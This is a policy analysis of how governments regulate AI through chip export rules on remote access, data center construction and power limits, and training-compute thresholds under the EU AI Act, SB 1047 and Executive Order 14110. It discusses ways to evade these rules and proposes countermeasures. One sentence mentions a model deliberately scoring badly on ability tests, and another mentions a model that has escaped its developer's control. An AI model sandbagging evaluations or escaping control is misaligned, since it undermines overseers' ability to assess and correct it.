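An exporter needs a license under the data center provision only if it has "knowledge" that its buyer will serve Chinese customers. To keep companies from staying ignorant on purpose, the bureau requires "robust due diligence", including checks on direct and indirect ownership. But a seller can check only what it can find, and a buyer can sign up a Chinese customer long after the sale.

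Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the bureau is already stretched thin by hardware controls. It now also has to handle licenses for five more countries and for data centers worldwide, and enforce a rule that Commerce said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen one of the bureau's rules written elsewhere.

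Operators may also challenge it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable". A company accused of breaking the law by renting out chips could answer that it relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

### The American half of the gap

The rule covers data centers abroad. Like other export controls, it doesn't apply to chips that an American company buys for a site in Virginia, even if the company rents them to a customer in Beijing. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. Little public information exists about how much they already rent there. Tan suspects they prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on American soil.

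Earlier proposals would have reached these data centers. Here is how they compare with the rule now in force:

| Measure | Data centers covered | Main requirement | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal (January 2024) | American clouds and their foreign resellers | Verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs | Not in force |
| Diffusion rule (January 2025) | Foreign, through limits on chip exports | Government approval for operators that want large quantities | Formally rescinded in November 2026 |
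| Remote Access Security Act | American and foreign | Gives Commerce the power to control remote access | Passed the House in January 2026, not yet law |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Foreign | License above 12 million TPP for customers tied to D:5 countries or Macau | In force |

The 2024 proposal began as a measure against hackers who rented American servers under false names. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, and President Biden's 2023 order added reporting on those customers' AI training. The proposal would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email, phone number and IP addresses, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

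The proposal would have given officials information without requiring permission for each rental. Its weakness was that providers would have had to work out which training runs were dangerous when they might have known only the size of each run. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

The diffusion rule regulated rented computing through data center operators. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the approval process for large data centers would have closed off most rented access, leaving only smaller quantities available through companies in the middle group of countries. Some of the rule's conditions have survived its repeal. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration had already been imposing many of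 the same customer checks through deals with individual countries and projects.

The Remote Access Security Act would change the law to let Commerce regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through internet or cloud services, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. This would cover both American and foreign data centers and give remote-access rules a firmer legal basis than the 2009 opinion allows. A 2024 version of the bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* reports that the House passed the new version on January 12, 2026, and that the Senate bill has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Even if it becomes law, renting will stay legal until Commerce writes rules under it.

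### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows what the new rule might have changed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Before November 19 it could do that legally. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which was already illegal.

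Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to run the company. The Justice Department then took over the investigation as a criminal matter. Singapore has confirmed its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

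In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, and testified to Congress in December as the company's former chief executive.

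If the November rule had existed earlier, each shipment to Megaspeed in Singapore or Malaysia would have needed a license, and officials could have asked about its customers before the chips left instead of finding out afterward. But officials would still have needed location checks to know whether a server stayed in Malaysia, and the rule wouldn't have made them act faster on a case they had already opened.

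### Who bears the cost

Small cloud companies outside the United States bear the largest burden. A company with 1,000 chips in Bangkok has to find out who owns its customers, decide whether their use is exempt, and wait for a license before it can expand. An American competitor in the same city can get chips without the country license. The rule therefore moves some business to American cloud companies, including business unrelated to China.

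Tracing ownership is difficult even for large companies. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), which covers a separate American rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, found no commercial tool that could combine ownership across the government's lists. Parker Poe also warned that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might forbid collecting the data. Remote-access checks could run into the same conflict, since a provider can't know which customers have a Chinese parent until it has checked all of them. Still, checking ownership intrudes on customers' privacy much less than inspecting their code, which is a good reason to prefer rules based on customers' identity to rules based on their computations.

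Governments in Southeast Asia have a lot at stake. Tan expects the region's data center market to pass $30 billion by 2030, and American cloud giants are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Much of this capacity will go to Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years. Tan sees a risk that operators will turn to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, but notes that China currently has few to export. The risk will grow if that changes.

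China's government might also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after Washington announced the rule (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). In 2025, after the United States extended export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year. The threat of retaliation is serious because China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets.

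Letting Chinese companies keep renting might also help American intelligence agencies. American law allows the agencies to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and Tan argues that this might reveal what Chinese developers are building. Nobody outside the agencies knows how much they learn this way. The argument is also much stronger for American clouds than for a Malaysian company's data center, so it is a weak objection to the November rule.

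### Finding large sites from outside

A regulator that doesn't trust operators can look for their data centers. An H200 chip draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 140 megawatts, the average use of more than 100,000 American homes, and almost all of that power turns into heat.

A large data center leaves evidence at every stage. The developer needs planning permission, a grid connection and often a permit for backup generators, and in many places those documents are public. Satellite images show the halls, substation and cooling units. An analyst can count the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much computing it can hold. Thermal images can show whether it is running. Construction usually takes a year or more, so officials get early warning.

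None of this shows who is using the chips. It also doesn't help much with the November threshold, because the 760 H200s needed to cross it use only about one megawatt, far below the 20 megawatts that some American proposals use to define a large data center. They could fit in a few rows of a building that also houses servers for banks and hospitals. Satellites can find a site for training frontier models, but regulators need the operator's records to find a rental just over 12 million TPP.

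### Splitting the work

Developers have trained models across more than one site for years. Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 across several of its data centers, connected by its own fast network. The November rule accounts for this by adding up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company with linked data centers in Singapore and Malaysia therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's computing between them.

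The harder case is a customer that rents from unrelated companies and connects the sites itself. In ordinary training the chips combine their results after every step, so a slow connection would leave them idle. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (weights) and each update takes one byte per parameter. Sending the update over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take 80 seconds, but the training step itself may take ten.

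To avoid this, each site can train its own copy of the model and combine it with the others only occasionally. If the sites exchange updates after every 100 steps, they spend about 7 percent of the time waiting instead of nearly 90 percent. The copies diverge between exchanges, so each step may improve the model a little less.

In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, using machines on three continents. By the standard estimate, the run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/1,600 of 10^26. Developers have had two years to improve the method, so that ratio probably overstates how hard it would be to reach 10^26 this way now. But the method started far behind the frontier, and a developer that wants the best model soon still has good reasons to put its chips in one place.

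But evading the November rule wouldn't require thousands of sites. Forty rentals of 750 H200s, each just under the threshold, would total 30,000 chips. At a third of peak speed, they could do 10^26 FLOP in about four months if the sites worked together without loss of efficiency. If a different shell company made each rental from a different provider, each provider would see one modest customer and have no reason to connect it to the others. Banks deal with split transactions partly by reporting suspicious patterns to a central agency. Cloud providers could similarly report rentals well below the licensing threshold to one office that compares owners, payments and dates. This would be less burdensome than requiring a license for every small rental, but it would need cooperation from the host countries. Proposed treaties that limit the size of a single cluster would need a similar reporting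 system.

### Which dangers an operator could stop

The November rule applies to customers based on where their parent company is headquartered. It therefore mainly addresses one of the four disasters, in which someone trains a frontier model outside the rules, and only if they have ties to a listed country. It doesn't cover a small group in Canada that rents 50 chips for work on a virus.

Operators could do more than the rule asks of them, because they can cut off a customer in the middle of a job, which an exporter can't do once a chip has shipped. If attackers were running thousands of AI agents on rented chips, the provider could shut them down within minutes of learning which accounts to close. A developer's own model that had escaped control would be harder to stop, because the developer might also run the data center.

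## Regulating electricity and construction

A cloud operator may know little about what its customers compute, but the local utility meters how much power the building draws. The developer also has to apply for a grid connection and local permits long before the data center starts using power. None of these processes had to be created for AI. In May 2026, New York's grid operator had nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in its queue, more than 8 of which had arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The queue overstates future construction because developers often apply in several places and build in one, but it gives officials a list of sites and sizes.

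Many officials hold this authority. The National Association of Counties' *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation* describes electricity markets as a federal and state responsibility, but says counties help decide where facilities go. A county board can therefore block a data center without waiting for Congress. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* counts more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions, which have blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects.

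Most of these officials worry about electricity prices, water and noise. Some members of Congress want to use the same control over construction to guard against catastrophic risk.

### The Moratorium Act

The furthest-reaching proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it in March 2026 as S. 4214, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York sponsors the House version. Its findings include an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. The bill would stop construction of "artificial intelligence data centers", which it defines as connected sites under common ownership or control that meet either of two tests:

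1. The site is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
2. The site has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and its design either delivers 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or cools the hardware with liquid.

An inspector can apply the second test using building plans. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so two in a rack reach the limit, while most ordinary office computing needs much less. But the test also covers a 25-megawatt bitcoin mine that keeps its machines in tanks of coolant and runs no AI. A developer could also avoid the test by putting one H100 server in each rack and cooling with air.

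The first test closes that loophole, but it has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't define "at scale". It's therefore unclear whether a 3-megawatt building with 2,000 H100s would qualify. An official would have to find out what the machines were doing, which is already difficult for cloud operators.

From the day of enactment, nobody could begin or continue building or upgrading a covered site. The ban would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal officials to review and approve AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, and include policies to prevent job losses. They would also have to keep new data centers from raising consumers' bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, and give communities the power to reject them.

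The sponsors are using the construction ban to press for a licensing law for models, through a condition on federal approval that has nothing to do with buildings. A later Congress could repeal the ban without meeting any of the conditions, but it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so the ban could outlast the majority that passed it.

The bill sets no fine, but the Energy Secretary could enforce it by issuing subpoenas, inspecting sites and making future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, emissions, noise and wages. The reports wouldn't have to cover chips, customers or training runs, even though the bill is partly about human extinction.

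The AI Data Center Moratorium Act's export clause goes far beyond the chip rules now in force. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of semiconductors, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet all the conditions, so the clause would immediately cut off allies such as Britain and Japan. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the clause as a way to stop a global race, and cites the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had said they would favor slowing down if other countries did the same. The clause would put pressure on other countries, but it would not restrict chips that Chinese companies make themselves.

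### What 20 megawatts can train

Three assumptions are enough to convert megawatts into FLOP: an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling; its peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s; and training reaches about 35 percent of that peak.

> chips = 20,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 13,300
>
> useful speed = 13,300 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s

A 20-megawatt site would therefore reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 25 days. It would reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, in about eight months.

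Nvidia's Blackwell B200, a common choice for data centers in 2026, peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If each one needs 2 kilowatts in total, the same site can run 10,000 of them and reach 10^25 FLOP in 15 days and 10^26 in 147. These figures are rough. Reaching 10^26 would take 206 days if training ran at 25 percent of peak and 103 days at 50 percent. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve any of these times.

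The B200 does about 70 percent more work per megawatt than the H100, which came out roughly two and a half years earlier. If that pace continues, work per megawatt will double about every three years. A 20-megawatt site built with 2032 chips would then reach 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days, and a legislature that wanted to hold computing constant would have to lower its limit to 5 megawatts. Better training methods would further weaken a fixed megawatt limit, as they do a limit on training compute. The Moratorium Act is less affected than a rule based only on megawatts would be, because its first test has no minimum size.

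### Rules about electricity bills

Several other measures set power thresholds for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require private data centers of 20 megawatts or more to get all their power, including backup, from off-grid sources starting 180 days after enactment. Sites already on the grid could stay connected for up to ten years if the Energy Department certified each year that they didn't raise other customers' rates. Operators could pay credits to offset an increase. Penalties for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

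Dietrich (2026), in *Mandated off-grid power could derail cloud expansion*, calls the bill a "troubling shift" for an industry that runs far more than AI. The bill would also make electricity use less useful for monitoring AI. A site with its own gas plant has no electricity bill from a utility, so a regulator would have to rely on fuel deliveries, air permits and the usage figures that the legislation requires operators to publish.

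The House took a milder approach. The committee text of the Ratepayer Protection Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), would set a standard under which data centers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the power plants and lines built to serve them, even if they later leave. States would only have to consider the standard, starting within one year and finishing within two, and could then reject it.

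An earlier draft of the House data center energy bill could have applied to any project of that size, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) objects to singling out data centers. The objection is reasonable for a rule about electricity bills, because a steel mill with the same demand can need the same new power lines. A rule about AI, however, has to take into account what the electricity is used for.

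The House passed the bill 417 to 3 in September 2026. It failed in the Senate on September 30, when a vote to take it up got 57 of the 60 votes needed (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it "toothless", and analysts said it would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026). Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, has a competing bill, the GRID Savings Act, that would give federal regulators authority over users above 150 megawatts. He planned to push his data center legislation if Democrats won the Senate (Siegel, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*, 2026), and in November they did. The GRID Act was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, when Hawley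 and Blumenthal requested one (Portuondo, Davidson and Acharya, *Senate roadblock sparks new competition over data center bills*, 2026).

### State pauses

States have moved faster than Congress. Maine's legislature passed a statewide data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. The North Dakota Legislature reviewed other states' measures and counted 15 states with moratorium bills in the 2025–26 session. According to the same review, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause in June for sites above 20 megawatts.

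Governor Kathy Hochul of New York then issued a narrower order on July 14, the first statewide moratorium to take effect. It pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more while officials study the industry's effects. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that Hochul expects the study to take about a year but that the order has no fixed deadline. Applications that the state had already deemed complete can go ahead. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* explains that research facilities can too, including Empire AI, a consortium that runs computers for AI research at New York universities. Exempting AI research is reasonable in an order meant to protect the grid from commercial demand, though it would make little sense in one meant to prevent dangerous AI.

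Using the B200 assumptions above, the power limits in these measures work out as follows:

| Power limit | Measure | B200s it can supply | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | Moratorium Act, GRID Act, New York legislature's bill | 10,000 | 147 |
| 50 MW | New York governor's order | 25,000 | 59 |
| 100 MW | Ratepayer Protection Act | 50,000 | 29 |
| 150 MW | GRID Savings Act | 75,000 | 20 |

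A developer could build a site just under Hochul's limit and still complete a training run of 10^26 operations there in two months. It could also build a larger site in Pennsylvania.

### The federal pause in Congress

Support for a national pause on data center construction grew during 2026 but stayed mostly on the left. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed one in June. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported that few colleagues followed him and that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided endorsing it.

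On November 17, two weeks after Democrats won both houses, a group of House members and members-elect urged Congress to pass the Sanders bill. Representative Jim McGovern called on "Americans from across the political spectrum" to demand a moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The next day, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, remained firmly opposed to data center bans. President Trump's administration wants more data centers, and Republicans who want federal action, such as Hawley, have focused on rules about who pays for power. The Sanders bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

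### What a construction ban leaves running

The Moratorium Act wouldn't close any existing data center. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could together do 10^26 FLOP in about four days. A company with that many chips could keep training frontier models throughout the ban, while a new competitor couldn't build a data center.

A ban would still slow growth. If American computing power would otherwise have tripled every year, a one-year freeze would leave it at a third of the level it would have reached. How strict the freeze is depends on the meaning of "upgrading", which the bill does not define. If replacing old chips is allowed, a 100-megawatt site could swap its H100s for B200s and gain 70 percent more computing power without drawing more electricity. A court might well treat the swap as an upgrade, since the bill counts server racks as part of a data center, but Congress should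 settle the question in the text.

A freeze would also affect people who pose no danger. The same data center may train a model in the morning and answer questions from hospitals and students in the afternoon, and a limit on its power capacity wouldn't distinguish between the two. With a fixed number of chips and rising demand, prices would rise for everyone who uses AI. The developer would decide what to cut, and it might cut customers' service before its own training runs, so the riskiest work could continue.

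A company could avoid a state construction pause by building elsewhere, but this would be harder under a federal pause. The Moratorium Act counts a site's power capacity whatever the source, so a company couldn't avoid it by building its own gas plant. If the company went abroad, the export clause would deny it American chips, but it could still rent the ones already there.

Supporters can accept much of this and still argue that a blunt limit works now. Construction sites are easy to find, and local inspectors already visit them. New York's order took effect the day Hochul signed it. On-chip meters won't be in enough chips until the 2030s, and regulators still disagree about how to test whether a model is dangerous. Sanders' office says the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". A company with billions of dollars in unfinished buildings would also have a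 strong reason to stop opposing safety laws.

A ban would work quickly, but it also needs an administration willing to enforce it. The extra time would reduce catastrophic risk only if Congress used it well. The bill demands a law requiring approval of AI products before release, but a developer could still run a dangerous model inside the company without approval. Officials would also need a way to decide which of the models covered by the law require close review.

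## Regulating models by the computing power used to train them

Legislators who want to single out the riskiest models have mostly relied on training compute. The developer estimates how many operations a training run will take. If the total exceeds a threshold set in law, the developer must notify the government, test the model or take on other duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common ways to make the estimate. One starts from the hardware:

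> training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

The other starts from the model. For a standard large language model:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training software corrects the model. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 35 percent of peak speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100s would take 99 days to do this, so an official can use hardware records to check an estimate based on the model's design.

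The European Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error in developers' estimates of training compute, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

### The fate of three thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, explain how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order didn't require red-teaming, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a company with no results to share would look irresponsible.

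President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025. Three weeks earlier, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the order's main threshold (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*), so that threshold probably never applied to a finished model.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in compute. The first condition was fixed, but the second would have required more computation as compute became cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applied. They also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, $100 million would buy roughly 3 × 10^26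 FLOP by late 2026, so the effective threshold would have doubled without any official changing it.

Governor Newsom asked in his veto message whether the state should choose which systems to regulate by their cost and computation, or evaluate their actual risks. California's later law, SB 53, kept the 10^26 figure and added a revenue test for its heavier duties.

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold is in force. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, which may be before training begins. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million,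 whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The developer can contest the classification by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards make a powerful model safe. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users.

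### What counts toward the total

The Commission tells developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. It gives several examples:

| Computation spent on | Counts toward the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer builds on | Yes |
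| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety testing | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training the larger model used as a teacher in distillation | No |

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts toward the new model's training total. The computation behind public synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text. Read literally, this exemption lets a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

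A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Few companies will reach that level. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning uses around 1 percent of pretraining compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model.

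The one-third test also gets harder to meet as models grow. A company could use just under 10^26 FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP without meeting the test, even though that is nearly ten times the Act's threshold for a new model. SB 1047 would have covered that company, because it treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as new if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

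*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning, a much smaller change than the original training, can remove the safeguards built into a model, though the company hosting the model can still impose its own controls.

### The dispute over the proxy

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a very crude measure of risk. More compute usually reduces a model's loss, its error in predicting text. Lower loss usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk, but each of these relationships is loose.

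Supporters defend the measure mainly because it is practical. A developer can estimate compute before training and secure the weights from the start. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the customer's code. With a given training method, a developer can't easily cheat by using less compute without making the model worse, whereas it could cheat on an ability test by making the model score badly on purpose. Compute also tracks cost. A training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, more than most universities and startups could afford.

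Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B on a public leaderboard, although it has 8 billion parameters and Falcon has 180 billion. Hooker also reports that the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

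These comparisons overstate the effect of better data and methods because they count parameters, not training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon 180B therefore used about five times as much compute, although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. Better data and methods still outweighed the extra compute in this case.

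Hooker's case against the separate biology threshold is stronger. Executive Order 14110 set that threshold at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that much computing power but posed no obviously different risk from earlier models. A developer could also keep biological data below half of the training data and face only the 10^26 threshold. Heim and Koessler themselves doubt that a compute threshold suits specialized biology tools, whose abilities depend more on data quality.

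Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism overlooks the threshold's purpose. They would use it only to select which models officials examine, and use later tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. Hooker would instead combine several measures into a risk index, with thresholds that move automatically as new models appear.

### Computation after pretraining

On September 12, 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller model than o1. OpenAI reported that o1-mini solved 70 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 74 percent for o1. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time, solved about one in eight. OpenAI hasn't published o1-mini's training compute, but it was presumably below 10^26 operations, since no known model had passed that figure by the end of the year. SB 1047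 therefore probably would not have covered it.

Part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later stages used so little computation. That was reasonable in 2024, but in July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. The EU total includes reinforcement learning and seems to include the trial answers the model generates during it. Caputo had warned that the Act's wording on cumulative training compute might have to be read broadly to cover reasoning models, and the Commission has since read it that way.

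The rest of the improvement came from inference, because o1-mini reasons at length before it answers. Ansari finds that the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice do not address inference. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or tries repeatedly.

Extra inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of someone who runs a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute and might be unable to use most of it well. Adding inference to the legal total would create another problem, because the total would depend on how people use the model. The same model could exceed the threshold in a laboratory that spends $1,000 on each question but not on a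 student's laptop.

A fixed compute threshold also fits poorly with the way developers now build models. Suppose a company stops a training run after 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it continues from the saved weights and adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP, its total under EU rules is 1.2 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. If it instead uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new model from scratch, applying only what its engineers learned from the first run, the total is 4 × 10^24.

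Continual learning, in which a developer keeps training a model after release, raises a similar problem. The Commission treats a model and the same developer's later versions of it as one model, so the total computing power counted keeps growing. A model released at 7 × 10^24 that gains 10^23 a week would cross the threshold after 30 weeks. The developer would then have to assess the risks of a model that millions of people might already be using.

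### Distillation and other ways under a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to make a model more capable with less of the computing power that counts toward a regulatory threshold. A developer can fine-tune a model extensively, use an existing model to help train a new one, enlarge a trained model instead of starting over, or use more computing power for inference.

One proposal would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. The proposal treats a 2 percent drop in loss as the smallest clearly real improvement, and achieving it takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4 percent more. Enlarging a trained model can save 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The EU rule counts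 the smaller model's training, but the total can still be well below that of training from scratch.

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model, creates the largest gap between a model's ability and its counted compute. The student gets clean, worked examples of what the teacher learned from much more text. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. For policy purposes, Pistillo and Villalobos assume up to a tenfold saving, based partly on students about a tenth the size of their teachers. That assumption is generous, since a small student may match its teacher on the tested tasks and do much worse on others.

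A developer can also distill its own model, keeping a powerful teacher in-house and selling only the student. The order would have covered the teacher, because it applied to companies developing a model above 10^26 operations, whether or not they released it. The AI Act is less clear. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, though Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for systems in internal use.

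### Alder and Birch

In a hypothetical example, a company called Alder trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and spending $200 million. Another company, Birch, trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Birch then buys 100 billion tokens of answers from Alder's service and trains its model on those too. Birch's model scores almost as well as Alder's on programming and biology tests.

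Training on the answers adds about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Because the answers aren't public, Birch must also count the computation Alder used to write them, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Birch would have to guess that figure if Alder keeps its model's size secret. Birch's EU total is about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 percent of Alder's, because it doesn't include the computation used to train Alder's model.

| Measure | Alder's duties | Birch's duties |
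|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Report training plans, security and test results | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Write a safety plan and take reasonable care | None |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Full systemic-risk duties | Documentation and copyright duties, unless the Commission designates the model |

Birch has some duties in the EU because the Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. But those duties don't include testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

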